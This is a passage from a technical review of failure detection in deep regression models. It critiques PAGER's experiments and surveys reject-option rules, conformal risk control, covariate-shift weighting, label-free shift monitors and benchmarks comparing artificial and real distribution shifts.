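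The times reported for the baselines may include training. DEUP's 18.2 seconds probably do, because a small error predictor should process 1,000 one-dimensional inputs in a fraction of a second. Thiagarajan and colleagues also mention training the autoencoder when they explain Data-SUITE's time. Training happens once, whereas PAGER has to compute its scores for every new batch. If DEUP's time does include training, DEUP could be the faster method in a system that processes millions of inputs.

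### Single figures without a spread

None of the results has an error bar or a standard deviation, so a reader cannot tell how much they would change if the researchers retrained the networks from different random weights. A few of the figures look like averages. On Puma with gaps, PAGER's FP of 9.67% corresponds to 14.5 of the 150 inputs at the riskier levels, and half an input can only come from averaging at least two runs. Most of the other figures for Kinematics and Puma match whole numbers of inputs, as a single run would produce.

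This variation can be large in other work on the same problem. *Beyond the Norms* (2024) presents another detector of large regression errors and reports the mean and standard deviation of its false positive rate at a true positive rate of 90%. On kin8nm, a simulated robot arm, the proposed detector and the best baseline both had a mean of 0.33 at the loosest error tolerance, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.20. On a power dataset, their means were 0.68 and 0.69 at one tolerance, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06. That difference is too small relative to the spread to show which detector is better. At a looser tolerance, the means were further apart, at 0.67 and 0.74, but the standard deviations were also larger, at 0.09 and 0.11. PAGER's results have no standard deviations, so a gap of that size in them would appear to show that one detector was better.

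### How the baselines got four levels

PAGER's table assigns risk levels from two scores, but DEUP returns only one. The paper does not explain how the researchers divided the baselines' inputs into four levels, and that choice affects every metric. For instance, if a baseline flagged fewer inputs than PAGER, it would tend to have more misses for that reason alone.

On the Boston house prices, the published percentages are consistent with all the detectors using the same group sizes, so the comparison of misses there is probably fair. The results for the one-variable functions are less clear. DEUP's FN of 6.19% on the parabola would be 7.7 of 125 inputs, which is not a whole number, so the researchers either averaged several runs or gave DEUP levels of a different size. If they had published each detector's full ranking, anyone could compare the detectors at the same number of alarms.

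Halving every error would leave FN and FP unchanged, so a network trained with anchoring could be less accurate than an ordinary one and still get excellent scores on both.

### The detectors that are missing

The most obvious omission is a deep ensemble. Gustafsson and colleagues reported that other methods had struggled to beat it, and like PAGER, it needs no labels beyond the training set. Thiagarajan and colleagues also leave out Monte Carlo dropout, Gaussian processes and density in a network's feature space. They discuss one conformal method that works in feature space, but exclude it from the experiments because it requires labelled calibration data.

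A comparison with a nearest-neighbour score, which ignores the targets, would have been especially useful. If the two had performed equally well, reverse anchoring would be an elaborate way to measure distance from the training inputs. A clear win for PAGER would have been good evidence that its score also reflects something about the model's errors.

### Withheld targets reward the detection of unfamiliar inputs

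Withholding part of the target range ties error closely to unfamiliarity, particularly in the tails version. A network trained without targets above the 70th percentile will tend to predict too low for inputs that belong there, and the error grows as the true value rises further above that percentile.

Suppose a test set has 1,600 inputs, 480 (30%) of them from the withheld range. Suppose also that the 320 largest errors are all among these 480, and the 320 smallest are all among the other 1,120. A detector that identifies the withheld inputs perfectly, but has no other information about the model's errors, could flag 600 inputs, the same number as PAGER, by taking all 480 withheld inputs and 120 of the others at random. It would flag all 320 of the largest errors, so its FN would be 0%. On average, about 34 of its 600 flagged inputs (120 × 320/1,120) would have the smallest errors, so its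 FP would be 5.7%.

This detector would match or beat PAGER's FN in all six of the tails tests for which the paper gives numbers. Good results in such tests therefore don't show that a detector can estimate risk beyond flagging new inputs. The gaps tests are less favourable to this detector, because a network may interpolate well across a gap in the middle. PAGER's average FN was higher in the gaps tests (7.8%) than in the tails tests (5.3%), although Kinematics and the ailerons were exceptions.

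The shifts in SkillCraft, and perhaps in the drug data, are closer to those that occur naturally. PAGER had 43% and 44% fewer misses than DEUP on these two datasets, a far smaller lead than on Airfoil and NO2, where the gaps in the data were artificial. Two datasets are too few to establish that PAGER's advantage shrinks under natural shifts, but they are a better guide than Airfoil and NO2 to what a new user might see.

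The experiments also leave out concept shift and cases where large errors come mainly from noise inside the training range. The published tests use only tables and images, although LLNL quotes Narayanaswamy as saying that PAGER works on any type of data, including text, time series and graphs.

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these results or a later direct comparison of PAGER with other methods. In its description of PAGER, LLNL repeats the claim that the method "consistently outperforms" others, but gives no measurements from the physics simulations.

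## Where should the alarm threshold be set, and what can be guaranteed?

PAGER raises an alarm for a fixed share of each batch, regardless of how large the errors are. A user who knows the cost of an alarm can instead set the threshold based on that cost. With labelled examples, the user can also limit how often failures are missed, as long as future inputs resemble those examples.

### When to answer and when to abstain

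A model with a reject option can abstain, leaving the input to a person or a slower method. Suppose each abstention incurs a loss of λ and each answer incurs a loss equal to its squared error. The average loss from answering at x is then the pointwise risk, which is the noise variance σ²(x) plus the squared bias, the squared distance of the prediction from the true mean μ(x). This model achieves its lowest total expected loss by answering when the risk is at most λ and abstaining otherwise.

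An ideal predictor returns the mean, so its squared bias is zero and only the noise variance contributes to its error. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) proves that the best possible system predicts the mean where σ²(x) ≤ λ and abstains elsewhere. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule to costs that differ between inputs. The extended rule would suit a power plant where checking a forecast costs more at night than during the day.

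A real model also has a squared bias, and ignoring it can be a serious mistake. Suppose the plant's operator sets λ to 9, the squared error of a prediction that is off by 3 megawatts.

| Day | Noise variance | Squared bias | Expected squared error | Decision from noise variance | Decision from expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 1 | 5 | Answer | Answer |
| Gusty | 16 | 0 | 16 | Abstain | Abstain |
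| Heatwave | 1 | 25 | 26 | Answer | Abstain |

A cut-off on the noise variance alone gives an expected total loss of 5 + 9 + 26 = 40 over the three days. A cut-off on the expected squared error gives 5 + 9 + 9 = 23. Abstaining every day would give 27, so the noise-variance cut-off is worse here than having no model.

Denis and colleagues also give a formula for how far a system falls short of the ideal one. The shortfall is the squared bias on the answered inputs, plus the gap between σ²(x) and λ wherever the decision to answer or abstain differs from the ideal one. For the better of the two rules, this is 1 for the ordinary day and |1 − 9| = 8 for the heatwave. These add up to 9, the difference between the rule's total loss of 23 and the ideal system's 4 + 9 + 1 = 14. Most of the shortfall comes from the heatwave, which an ideal predictor could have answered almost perfectly, so a better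 model is the remedy there.

σ²(x) is unknown in practice, so Denis and colleagues estimate it by training a second model on the first model's squared errors, much as DEUP does. If those errors come from held-out examples, the estimate also includes the bias, which brings the decision closer to the right one.

The estimate is least reliable where training examples are scarce. Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, therefore make abstention the default and answer only if there is good evidence that the variance is below λ. Their method predicts from nearby training examples and does not use a deep network, although they suggest applying it to a network's features. In its simplest form, it takes the m training examples within a fixed distance of x, calculates the variance v of their targets, and answers if

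v ≤ λ (1 − z √(2/m))

With z = 1.645, the chance of answering an input whose true variance is λ or more is about 5% when m is large. For λ = 9, the model answers only if the estimated variance is below 7.5 with 200 neighbours, or below 4.3 with 20. With five or fewer neighbours, the bracket is negative and the model always abstains. In the parabola example, the model would abstain at x = 2.5 under this rule if the distance was too short to reach beyond the gap, whereas an ensemble would answer there if its members agreed.

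### A fixed cost or a fixed abstention rate

Denis and colleagues prefer to fix the abstention rate because a given abstention cost λ is hard to interpret and can lead to an arbitrarily high abstention rate. Cheng and colleagues believe that users can state a cost more easily than a rate. Which is easier depends on the user. An operator whose engineers can check 20 forecasts in every 100 knows the rate but may not know the cost of an abstention. An operator who can redo any prediction with a slow simulation can use its computing time as the cost.

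For a fixed population of inputs, the two approaches give the same family of rules. To abstain on 20% of inputs, an ideal predictor uses the 80th percentile of the noise variance as its cut-off. If that percentile is 16, the operator is in effect treating each abstention as a loss of 16. An operator who finds that value far too high or too low should reconsider the abstention rate.

Setting the cut-off for a fixed abstention rate requires only unlabelled inputs, because the true values do not affect how many scores exceed the cut-off. Denis and colleagues prove that the actual rate approaches the target as the number N of these inputs grows, with a typical gap proportional to 1/√N. For a 20% target, the gap is about 2 percentage points with 400 inputs and 0.4 with 10,000. This guarantee covers only the rate, so a model with a useless score would meet the target just as reliably without reducing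 its error.

The approaches differ when the inputs become harder. If the expected squared error doubles everywhere, a rule with a fixed penalty for abstaining will abstain more often. A rule with a stored cut-off will too, if the score rises with the error. A rule that abstains on the riskiest fifth of each batch, such as one using PAGER's percentiles, still answers the other four fifths.

The best rule also depends on how the user measures error. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, study models that predict a whole distribution instead of one number. They measure error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the predicted probability of staying below each possible value with what happened. If F(u) is the true probability that the target is at most u, the best possible average score at an input is

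∫ F(u) (1 − F(u)) du

Dombry and Zaoui call this quantity the entropy and prove that the ideal model should abstain where it exceeds λ. Entropy and variance can rank inputs differently. Suppose the target for input A is 0 or 10 with equal probability, while the target for input B is 10 with probability 99% and 110 with probability 1%. The variances are 25 for A and 99 for B, so a rule based on squared error rejects B first. The entropies are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for A and 0.0099 × 100 = 0.99 for B, so a rule based on the CRPS rejects A first. The rankings differ because squared error gives far more weight to the rare extreme value.

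None of these rules helps if the score is poor. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, tested several scores on two deep forecasting networks, NHITS and KAN. Their own method trains a second model to predict where a forecast's error will rank among the errors for the same series. The second model uses only features of the recent values, such as trend and variability, so it can reject an input before the network makes a forecast. The table gives the average relative error (sMAPE) on the forecasts kept by a cut-off meant to reject 40%.

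| Dataset and network | No abstention | Predicted error rank | Interval width | Actual error (best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly tourism, NHITS | 0.307 | 0.226 | 0.343 | 0.182 |
| Quarterly tourism, KAN | 0.272 | 0.180 | 0.259 | 0.144 |
| M1 competition, quarterly, KAN | 0.143 | 0.042 | 0.131 | 0.033 |

On the monthly tourism data, rejecting the forecasts with the widest intervals raised the average error by 12%, so rejecting forecasts at random would have worked better. The ranks predicted by the second model worked much better, but the researchers had first adapted that model to labelled forecasts from the same collection. They note that its scores are relative and carry no probabilistic guarantee.

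### When abstaining more harms a subgroup

Even with a good score, abstaining can reduce the average error while raising the error for some people. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found this in a dataset of medical expenses for 662 women and 338 men. As the model abstained more often, its error fell for women but rose for men.

They explain the effect with an artificial example. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is their sum plus noise. The noise variance is 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂ for the majority, who make up 90% of the people, and 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂) for the minority. Noise therefore rises with x₂ for the majority and falls for the minority. A model trained without group membership learns the average variance, 0.1x₁ + 0.12x₂ + 0.015, which mostly reflects the majority. It then makes predictions for inputs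 with a low x₂, where the minority's noise is greatest.

These formulas give the following mean squared errors for a model that predicts the sum perfectly:

| Share answered | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Half, by variance given both features | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| Half, by variance given x₁ only | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Answering only half the inputs cuts the model's overall error by 30% but raises its error on the minority group by 12%. As the share answered shrinks towards zero, the error approaches 0 for the majority and 0.15 for the minority. If the score ignores x₂, both groups benefit equally, but the overall error is higher than with the first score.

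Shah and colleagues propose that abstaining more should never raise any group's error, a condition they call monotonic selective risk. They prove that this holds if the model's internal features predict the same mean and variance of the target for every group, and the model uses that mean as its prediction and that variance as its score. To approximate this, they add a training penalty when predictions fitted to one group work badly for another. The model needs to be given each person's group only during training.

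On the medical expenses data, one version of the penalty cut the error for men, averaged over all abstention rates, from 0.044 to 0.017, and another cut it from 0.018 to 0.012. The first comparison is uncertain because the unpenalised result had a standard deviation of 0.022 over five runs. On crime rates in American communities, the penalties cut the error by about 15% for communities where at least a fifth of residents are Black, but the overall error rose by 5% with one version and 16% with the other. All these networks had only two layers. Anyone with group labels in the calibration data can check any model for the effect by comparing each group's error at several cut-offs.

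### A limit on missed failures

Conformal risk control can limit how many failures a detector misses, whereas setting the threshold by cost or abstention rate does not. The method extends split conformal prediction, which limits how often intervals miss the true value, to other kinds of loss.

Suppose there are n labelled calibration examples and a fixed list of possible cut-offs. The detector flags every input whose score is above the cut-off t. Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss on example i, with a value between 0 and B. A flagged input has zero loss, and lowering the cut-off never increases the loss on any example. Choose the highest t for which

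(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and flag everything if no t satisfies this. If the next example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its expected loss is at most α.

To limit misses, the user sets the loss to 1 for a failure that the detector does not flag and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. With 999 calibration examples and an α of 5%, the number of misses plus 1 must be at most 50, so the user picks the highest cut-off that gives no more than 49 misses. The probability that the next input is an unflagged failure is then at most 5%.

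To prove this, suppose we also knew the true value for the next input and chose the highest cut-off with at most 50 misses among all 1,000 examples. Since the order of the examples carries no information, the next input is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is a miss is at most 50 in 1,000. The real cut-off allows at most 49 misses among the other 999 examples, so the total is at most 50 even if the next input is a miss. The real cut-off is therefore never higher than the imagined one. Since a lower cut-off cannot add misses, the same limit of 50 in 1,000 applies to the real cut-off.

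The theorem holds for any score, including PAGER's, but applying it requires labelled calibration data, which PAGER alone does not need. A poor score only leads to more alarms. If 20% of inputs are failures and the score is random, the detector has to flag about 75% of all inputs to reduce unflagged failures to 5% of all inputs.

The limit applies to unflagged failures as a share of all inputs, which can make it useless when failures are rare. If only 4% of inputs are failures, a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies a 5% limit. A user who wants to catch 90% of failures should calibrate on failures alone. With 99 failures, the user can set the cut-off at the 10th lowest score and flag every input with that score or higher. The next failure is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so the chance that it falls below the cut-off is at most 10%. But at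 a failure rate of 1%, collecting 99 failures takes about 9,900 labelled inputs.

Conformal risk control does not directly limit the average error among the answered inputs, because that average can rise when the detector flags more inputs, as it did for detector A in the ten-day example.

One way around this is to choose a single cut-off in advance and test it on new labelled examples. If the model answers 59 of them without a failure, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of answers are failures, because a 5% failure rate would produce such a run only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). A user who wants to choose among 10 cut-offs with the same confidence, using the Bonferroni correction, needs 104 answers in a row without a failure.

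### What weighting for covariate shift needs

The limits above fail if the new inputs differ systematically from the calibration data. When only the frequencies of the inputs have changed, which is covariate shift, a user can correct for this by giving each calibration example a weight:

w(x) = (density of new inputs at x) / (density of calibration inputs at x)

Suppose the power plant's calibration data contains 900 cool days and 100 hot ones. The model fails on 2% of the cool days and 20% of the hot days, or 3.8% of days overall. If half of all future days are hot, each cool day gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each hot day a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted failure rate is 11%, which is the correct rate for the new climate.

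Tibshirani and colleagues use such weights to restore the coverage guarantee of conformal intervals under covariate shift. Their method takes a weighted quantile of the calibration errors instead of counting each error equally. The new input also has a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. If the input is so unusual that its weight is more than 10% of the total, a 90% interval has to be infinitely wide. That interval is still valid, but it gives the user no information about the true value.

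The correction works only if three conditions hold. First, the relation between input and target must stay the same, so that errors on past hot days are a fair guide to errors on future ones. Second, the calibration data must include every kind of input that will occur. If it has no mild days, there are no errors on mild days to reweight, and calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. Third, the user must know the weights. In practice, users estimate them from unlabelled inputs, and estimating densities is difficult when there are many features.

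Weighting also makes the calibration data less informative. A common measure of the equivalent number of unweighted examples is (Σw)²/Σw². For the power plant this is 1,000²/2,778, or 360, because the 100 hot days now carry half the total weight. If only one day in a thousand had been hot, the error on that day would have carried half the weight.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

No weighting or score can detect a change in the relation between input and target from unlabelled inputs alone. For example, two identical power plants could start with the same training data and the same model, then have the same temperatures over the next summer. On a 30 °C day, the first plant still produces 450 megawatts, but the second produces only 400 because its turbine is worn. The inputs are the same, so the model predicts 450 megawatts for both plants, which is correct for the first and 50 megawatts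 too high for the second.

A monitor that receives only the temperatures and the model's predictions gets identical information from both plants, so it must have the same probability of raising an alarm in each, even if it uses random numbers. If the engineers allow at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first plant, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of detecting the worn turbine in the second. This limit applies to every such monitor, and more temperature readings would not change it.

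A few labels are enough to tell the two cases apart. Suppose 5% of predictions fail in normal operation and 20% fail after the turbine wears out. If engineers measure the true output on 50 random days and raise an alarm when six or more predictions fail, they have a 3.8% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting the change.

Information about how the inputs were recorded can help too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from classification, in which a model predicts which users of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, users listen less. In another, a fault in joining two database tables sets some users' recorded activity to zero, although their behaviour has not changed. Recorded activity falls in both scenarios, but the true cancellation rate rises only in the first.

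Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1 score without new labels. One method reweights old examples to match the new inputs, assuming the relation between recorded activity and cancellation still holds. Another, optimal transport, pairs new inputs with old ones and assumes the outcomes have stayed the same. The table gives the average error in the F1 estimates.

| Change | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
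|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, but less accurate than assuming no change when it didn't. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step of the data processing, for example whether a join succeeded. An engineer can then reproduce the fault on old labelled data and measure how much it harms the model's performance.

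### Monitors that test whole batches

Some monitors test a whole batch of unlabelled inputs for a shift that harms the model. They can detect shifts too small to see in any single input, but an alarm does not identify which predictions are wrong. Two recent monitors, both for classification, look for signs of disagreement within the model.

D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, comes from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It works in four steps:

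1. Train a network whose last layer returns a distribution of class scores instead of fixed ones.
2. Draw many alternative sets of predictions for a batch of familiar inputs, and record the largest share of the batch on which any set disagrees with the network's usual predictions.
3. Repeat this for many familiar batches to learn the normal range.
4. Raise an alarm if the largest disagreement on a new batch is above, say, the 90th percentile of that range.

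With this cut-off, about 10% of batches trigger an alarm when nothing has changed. The table shows how often D3M and Detectron detected three shifts known to reduce accuracy. Detectron is an earlier monitor that has to retrain networks during use.

| Shift | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
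| New photographs of the same objects | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M does not need the training data after deployment, which matters when medical records are confidential. But its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on heart disease data with 50 inputs. A hospital that trained the monitor once could therefore end up with one much worse than average.

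In another test, the network predicted whether hospital patients would die within 14 days. Its accuracy hardly changed for patients admitted after the training period, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained the network on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added more patients of other ages, its performance fell and every monitor they tested detected the shift.

The second monitor is for tabular foundation models, networks that learn from millions of artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, call it CALD, for Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement. CALD briefly retrains the network's last layers to predict the labels of some familiar examples correctly while contradicting the network's earlier predictions on the new batch. If the batch resembles the familiar examples, these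 goals conflict and the error on the familiar examples stays high. If the batch is very different, the network can achieve both goals and the error falls. CALD raises an alarm when the error is unusually low compared with the errors from K familiar batches.

If the K familiar batches are exchangeable with the new one, the probability of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With an α of 5% and 50 familiar batches, this limit is about 7%. The guarantee requires settings chosen in advance, but the paper's main results use a learning rate selected using known shifts. In a separate test with a fixed learning rate, detection was similar on average and false alarm rates were close to the limit.

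CALD has two versions, one using the foundation model TabPFN and the other using TabICL. Of seven shifts that reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, the better of the two versions detected six at least 99% of the time and the seventh 71% of the time. On tissue slides from other hospitals, the TabPFN version detected the shift only 19% of the time, while the TabICL version detected it every time.

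The guarantee on false alarms covers only batches without shift. On four of seven shifts that did little or no harm, the better version raised no alarm at least 92% of the time. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, both versions raised an alarm at least 98% of the time. The method's proof that harmful shifts are detectable applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers checked it.

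The two-worlds argument applies to both D3M and CALD because they use no new labels, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude concept shift from CALD's scope. Both monitors would also need changes to work for regression. D3M counts how often two predicted classes differ, so a regression version would need a tolerance for how far apart two predictions can be before they count as different. CALD's training loss is defined in terms of class probabilities.

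### A detected shift can be harmless or disastrous

A test that detects any change in the inputs gives little idea of how much damage the change does. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) examined boosted-tree models on eight classification tasks from a company's supply chain before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Conformal prediction gave each input a set of classes, rather than an interval, and the set should include the correct class 90% of the time.

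All eight tasks went through the same period of disruption, but coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the correct class) fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and 77.1 on another. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight, and the size of the measured shift correlated at most 0.19 with the fall in coverage. With only eight tasks, a moderate relationship can't be ruled out. But because every task triggered an alarm, a manager could not have used the alarms alone to decide which models to switch off.

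Lee proposes a different warning sign, the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important feature. A model that relies heavily on one feature is vulnerable if that feature changes. The share can be calculated before the model is in use. Its rank correlation with the fall in coverage was 0.83, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 1.00. But coverage fell by 71 points in one task where the top feature's share was 47%, and by only 0.1 points in another where it was 43%. For neural networks the correlation was only 0.43, so the measure is a doubtful guide for deep regression models.

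## Do failure detectors hold up on real-world data?

A simple density filter caught more than 80% of a network's failures on artificial images but only about 10% on some real images. Both figures follow from a benchmark that Gustafsson and colleagues published in 2023, which still appears to be the most direct comparison of artificial and real shifts in deep regression. Newer studies of chemical reactions, forces between atoms, molecules and robot grasps help show when a detector can be expected to work.

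### Twelve image datasets

Six of the datasets are synthetic. In Cells, the network counts up to 200 cells in an artificial microscope image. In ChairAngle, it estimates the angle of a computer-drawn chair, from 0 to 90 degrees. The basic versions have no shift. The "tails" versions leave the extreme targets out of training, so the network trains only on images with about 50 to 150 cells or chairs at angles of 15 to 75 degrees. The "gap" versions leave out the middle of the range instead.

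The other six datasets contain real images. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest coverage among five methods whose intervals should contain 90% of the true values.

| Dataset | Quantity to predict | Training images | Test images | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssetWealth | Wealth index of a region, from satellite images | Some African countries | Other African countries | 82–87% |
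| VentricularVolume | Volume of the heart's left chamber, from ultrasound | Heart contracted | Heart filled | 60–80% |
| BrainTumourPixels | Tumour area in a brain scan | Random choice of scans | Other scans from the same collection | 87–89% |
| SkinLesionPixels | Area of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | 71–82% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | Area of cell nuclei in stained tissue | Two collections | A third, from other hospitals | 55–84% |
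| AerialBuildingPixels | Area of buildings, from the air | Austin and Chicago | West Tyrol in Austria | 64–81% |

All ten methods in the benchmark use the same kind of network, a ResNet-34. Five of them return an interval for every image: split conformal prediction, quantile regression, a network that predicts a mean and a variance (the Gaussian model), an ensemble of five plain networks, and an ensemble of five Gaussian models. The other five add a filter that rejects some images. Three of these filter a single Gaussian model's inputs by feature density, nearest-neighbour distance or predicted variance. The other two filter the Gaussian ensemble's inputs by feature density or disagreement among the members.

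Before testing, the researchers adjusted every method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of the validation images, which come from the same source as the training images. For each validation image, they calculated how far the true value lay outside the interval, counting the distance as negative if the value lay inside. For example, an interval from 40 to 60 gives 3 for a true value of 63 and −5 for a true value of 55. They took the 90% quantile of these numbers and moved both ends of every interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it was negative. A large fall in coverage on the test images must therefore come from a difference between the test and validation images.

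The adjustment worked when there was no distribution shift. All five unfiltered methods covered between 89.9% and 91.2% of the test images in Cells and ChairAngle. On the tails version of Cells, coverage fell to between 50% and 59%, and was highest for the Gaussian ensemble. The failures were concentrated in images whose counts were withheld from training. If the counts are spread evenly, half the test images have a count that also occurs in training. If the single Gaussian model covered 90% of that half, its overall coverage of 54% implies that it covered only about 19% of the other half.

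No method reached 90% coverage on any of the real datasets. Split conformal prediction covered 60% of the heart volumes and 64% of the aerial images, because its guarantee requires exchangeable data and the distribution shift breaks that assumption. It did best on the tissue images, where it covered 84% and the Gaussian ensemble only 55%. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why methods whose interval widths vary by input did so badly there.

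Intuition about the size of a shift was a poor guide to how far coverage would fall. The researchers expected an easier test when they replaced the West Tyrol images with images of Vienna or of Kitsap County in Washington State, but they found no clear trend. Coverage generally fell further where the network's average error rose more from validation to test images, although the tissue images did not fit this pattern. A user can measure that rise only with labels from the new setting.

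### The density filter on artificial and real images

The density filter rejects an image if its feature vector lies in a sparse region of the training data. The table shows the results of adding this filter to a single Gaussian model. Here, a failure is a true value outside the model's 90% interval. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

| Dataset | Coverage, all images | Coverage, accepted images | Images rejected | Failures caught | Rejected images that were failures |
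|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, tails | 54% | 89% | 46% | 87% | 86% |
| Cells, gap | 66% | 89% | 51% | 84% | 56% |
| ChairAngle, tails | 62% | 90% | 34% | 83% | 91% |
| ChairAngle, gap | 69% | 91% | 35% | 81% | 71% |
| AssetWealth | 84% | 85% | 6% | 10% | 24% |
| VentricularVolume | 73% | 75% | 29% | 35% | 32% |
| BrainTumourPixels | 87% | 88% | 3% | 10% | 49% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 80% | 82% | 15% | 25% | 34% |
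| HistologyNucleiPixels | 59% | 60% | 9% | 11% | 48% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 70% | 77% | 35% | 49% | 43% |

On the heart volumes, the filter does little better than random rejection. Out of 100 images, about 27 are failures. The filter rejects 29 images, of which about 9 are failures. Rejecting 29 at random would catch about 8.

On the artificial datasets, the filter rejected almost exactly the images with withheld targets. These make up about half of the cell test images, where the filter rejected 46% to 51% of all images, and about a third of the chair test images, where it rejected 34% to 35%. The remaining images resembled the validation set, so coverage on them returned to about 90%.

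The heart dataset is probably the closest real counterpart to the tails tests because its target range also shifts. The networks learned from contracted hearts and had to predict the larger volumes of filled ones. The ranges may overlap, since a large contracted heart can hold more than a small filled one. Even so, a shift towards larger targets was easy for the filter to detect in drawings of cells but very hard to detect in ultrasound images.

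Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of the input distribution than a simple density in feature space, but they leave the question open. They found no clear improvement from using mixtures of two or eight bell curves instead of four, 5 or 20 neighbours instead of 10, another distance measure for the neighbours, or a training technique that regularises the features.

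Part of the reason may be that real images vary in more ways. In artificial microscope images, little varies apart from the number and position of the cells, so a new count produces unusual features. Ultrasound images also differ in anatomy, viewing angle and image quality. If the training images already differ widely in these ways, a larger heart volume may not stand out. The benchmark does not test this explanation.

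Coverage is also an imperfect measure of failure detection. Filtering the heart images by disagreement within the Gaussian ensemble rejected 31% of them, but coverage fell from 80% to 76%. The ensemble's intervals are wider where its members disagree, and a wide interval is more likely to contain the true value. Rejecting those images could therefore have removed many large errors and still lowered coverage. The benchmark doesn't report the average error on the accepted test images, which would show whether the filter removed large errors.

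### What the gap means for PAGER's image tests

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested PAGER on cell counts and chair angles with part of the target range withheld. The density filter worked almost perfectly under these conditions but was of little use on the heart and tissue images, so PAGER's good results on cells and chairs are weak evidence of how it would do in a hospital. PAGER was not tested on any of the six real datasets in its paper, and the heart volumes would be a much harder test.

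Artificial gaps are still useful for ruling methods out, because a score that misses obvious gaps is unlikely to find subtler ones in real images. Filtering by predicted variance, for example, raised coverage only from 54% to 69% on the tails version of Cells, and on the gap version coverage fell from 66% to 65%.

The benchmark's networks and its 64-by-64-pixel images are small by current standards, but no one appears to have rerun it with newer models. *Density-Regression* (2024) tests a network designed to become less certain on inputs unlike its training data. In its examples of estimating depth from a photograph, confidence falls as the researchers strengthen the shift. That shift is artificial, and the density filter also did well on artificial shifts, so the result doesn't show whether the new design would close the gap on real-world data.

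Evidence from classification suggests that large pretrained networks have not solved failure detection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested such networks on satellite images with increasingly severe corruption, such as cloud and motion blur. On clean images, confidence was related to correctness. As corruption worsened, the gain in accuracy from rejecting the least confident 10% of images shrank to zero. For the most overconfident networks it became negative, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

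### Chemistry without a shift

Detectors have an easier task when test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, as in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*. The networks in this 2026 study predict how a gas in space changes over periods of up to 10,000 years, given its starting composition and temperature. Two of the four datasets describe gas like the early universe's, with 9 chemical species and 46 reactions. The other two describe molecular clouds, with 37 species and 287 reactions. The true values came from a conventional solver.

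The detector flags the predictions on which five networks disagree most. With both fully connected designs, it caught more than 80% of the catastrophic errors (the worst 1%) by flagging less than 20% of the predictions. If it flags 20%, at most one in 20 flagged predictions can be a catastrophic error.

The other two designs, which had to flag a much larger share, compress the starting state into a few numbers, follow those numbers through time and then expand them again. The table compares the simplest fully connected design with a design that compresses the state and uses a learned differential equation. It gives the spread and the error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of 10.

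| Dataset | Design | Average spread | Average error | Correlation of spread and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early universe | Fully connected | 0.154 | 0.101 | 0.58 |
| Early universe | Compressed | 0.251 | 0.686 | 0.27 |
| Early universe, varying conditions | Fully connected | 0.172 | 0.121 | 0.51 |
| Early universe, varying conditions | Compressed | 0.821 | 0.783 | 0.28 |
| Cloud | Fully connected | 0.111 | 0.054 | 0.80 |
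| Cloud | Compressed | 0.008 | 1.91 | 0.12 |
| Cloud, varying conditions | Fully connected | 0.144 | 0.083 | 0.82 |
| Cloud, varying conditions | Compressed | 0.197 | 1.49 | −0.02 |

The researchers attribute the difference to the assumptions built into the compressed designs, which leave ensemble members less room to differ. On the first cloud dataset, an extreme case, the five compressed networks typically agreed to within about 2%, but their predictions were off by a factor of about 80 on average.

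But close agreement can't be the whole explanation. On early-universe gas with varying radiation and metal content, the compressed networks disagreed by about the right amount on average, but their disagreement often didn't match the error of individual predictions.

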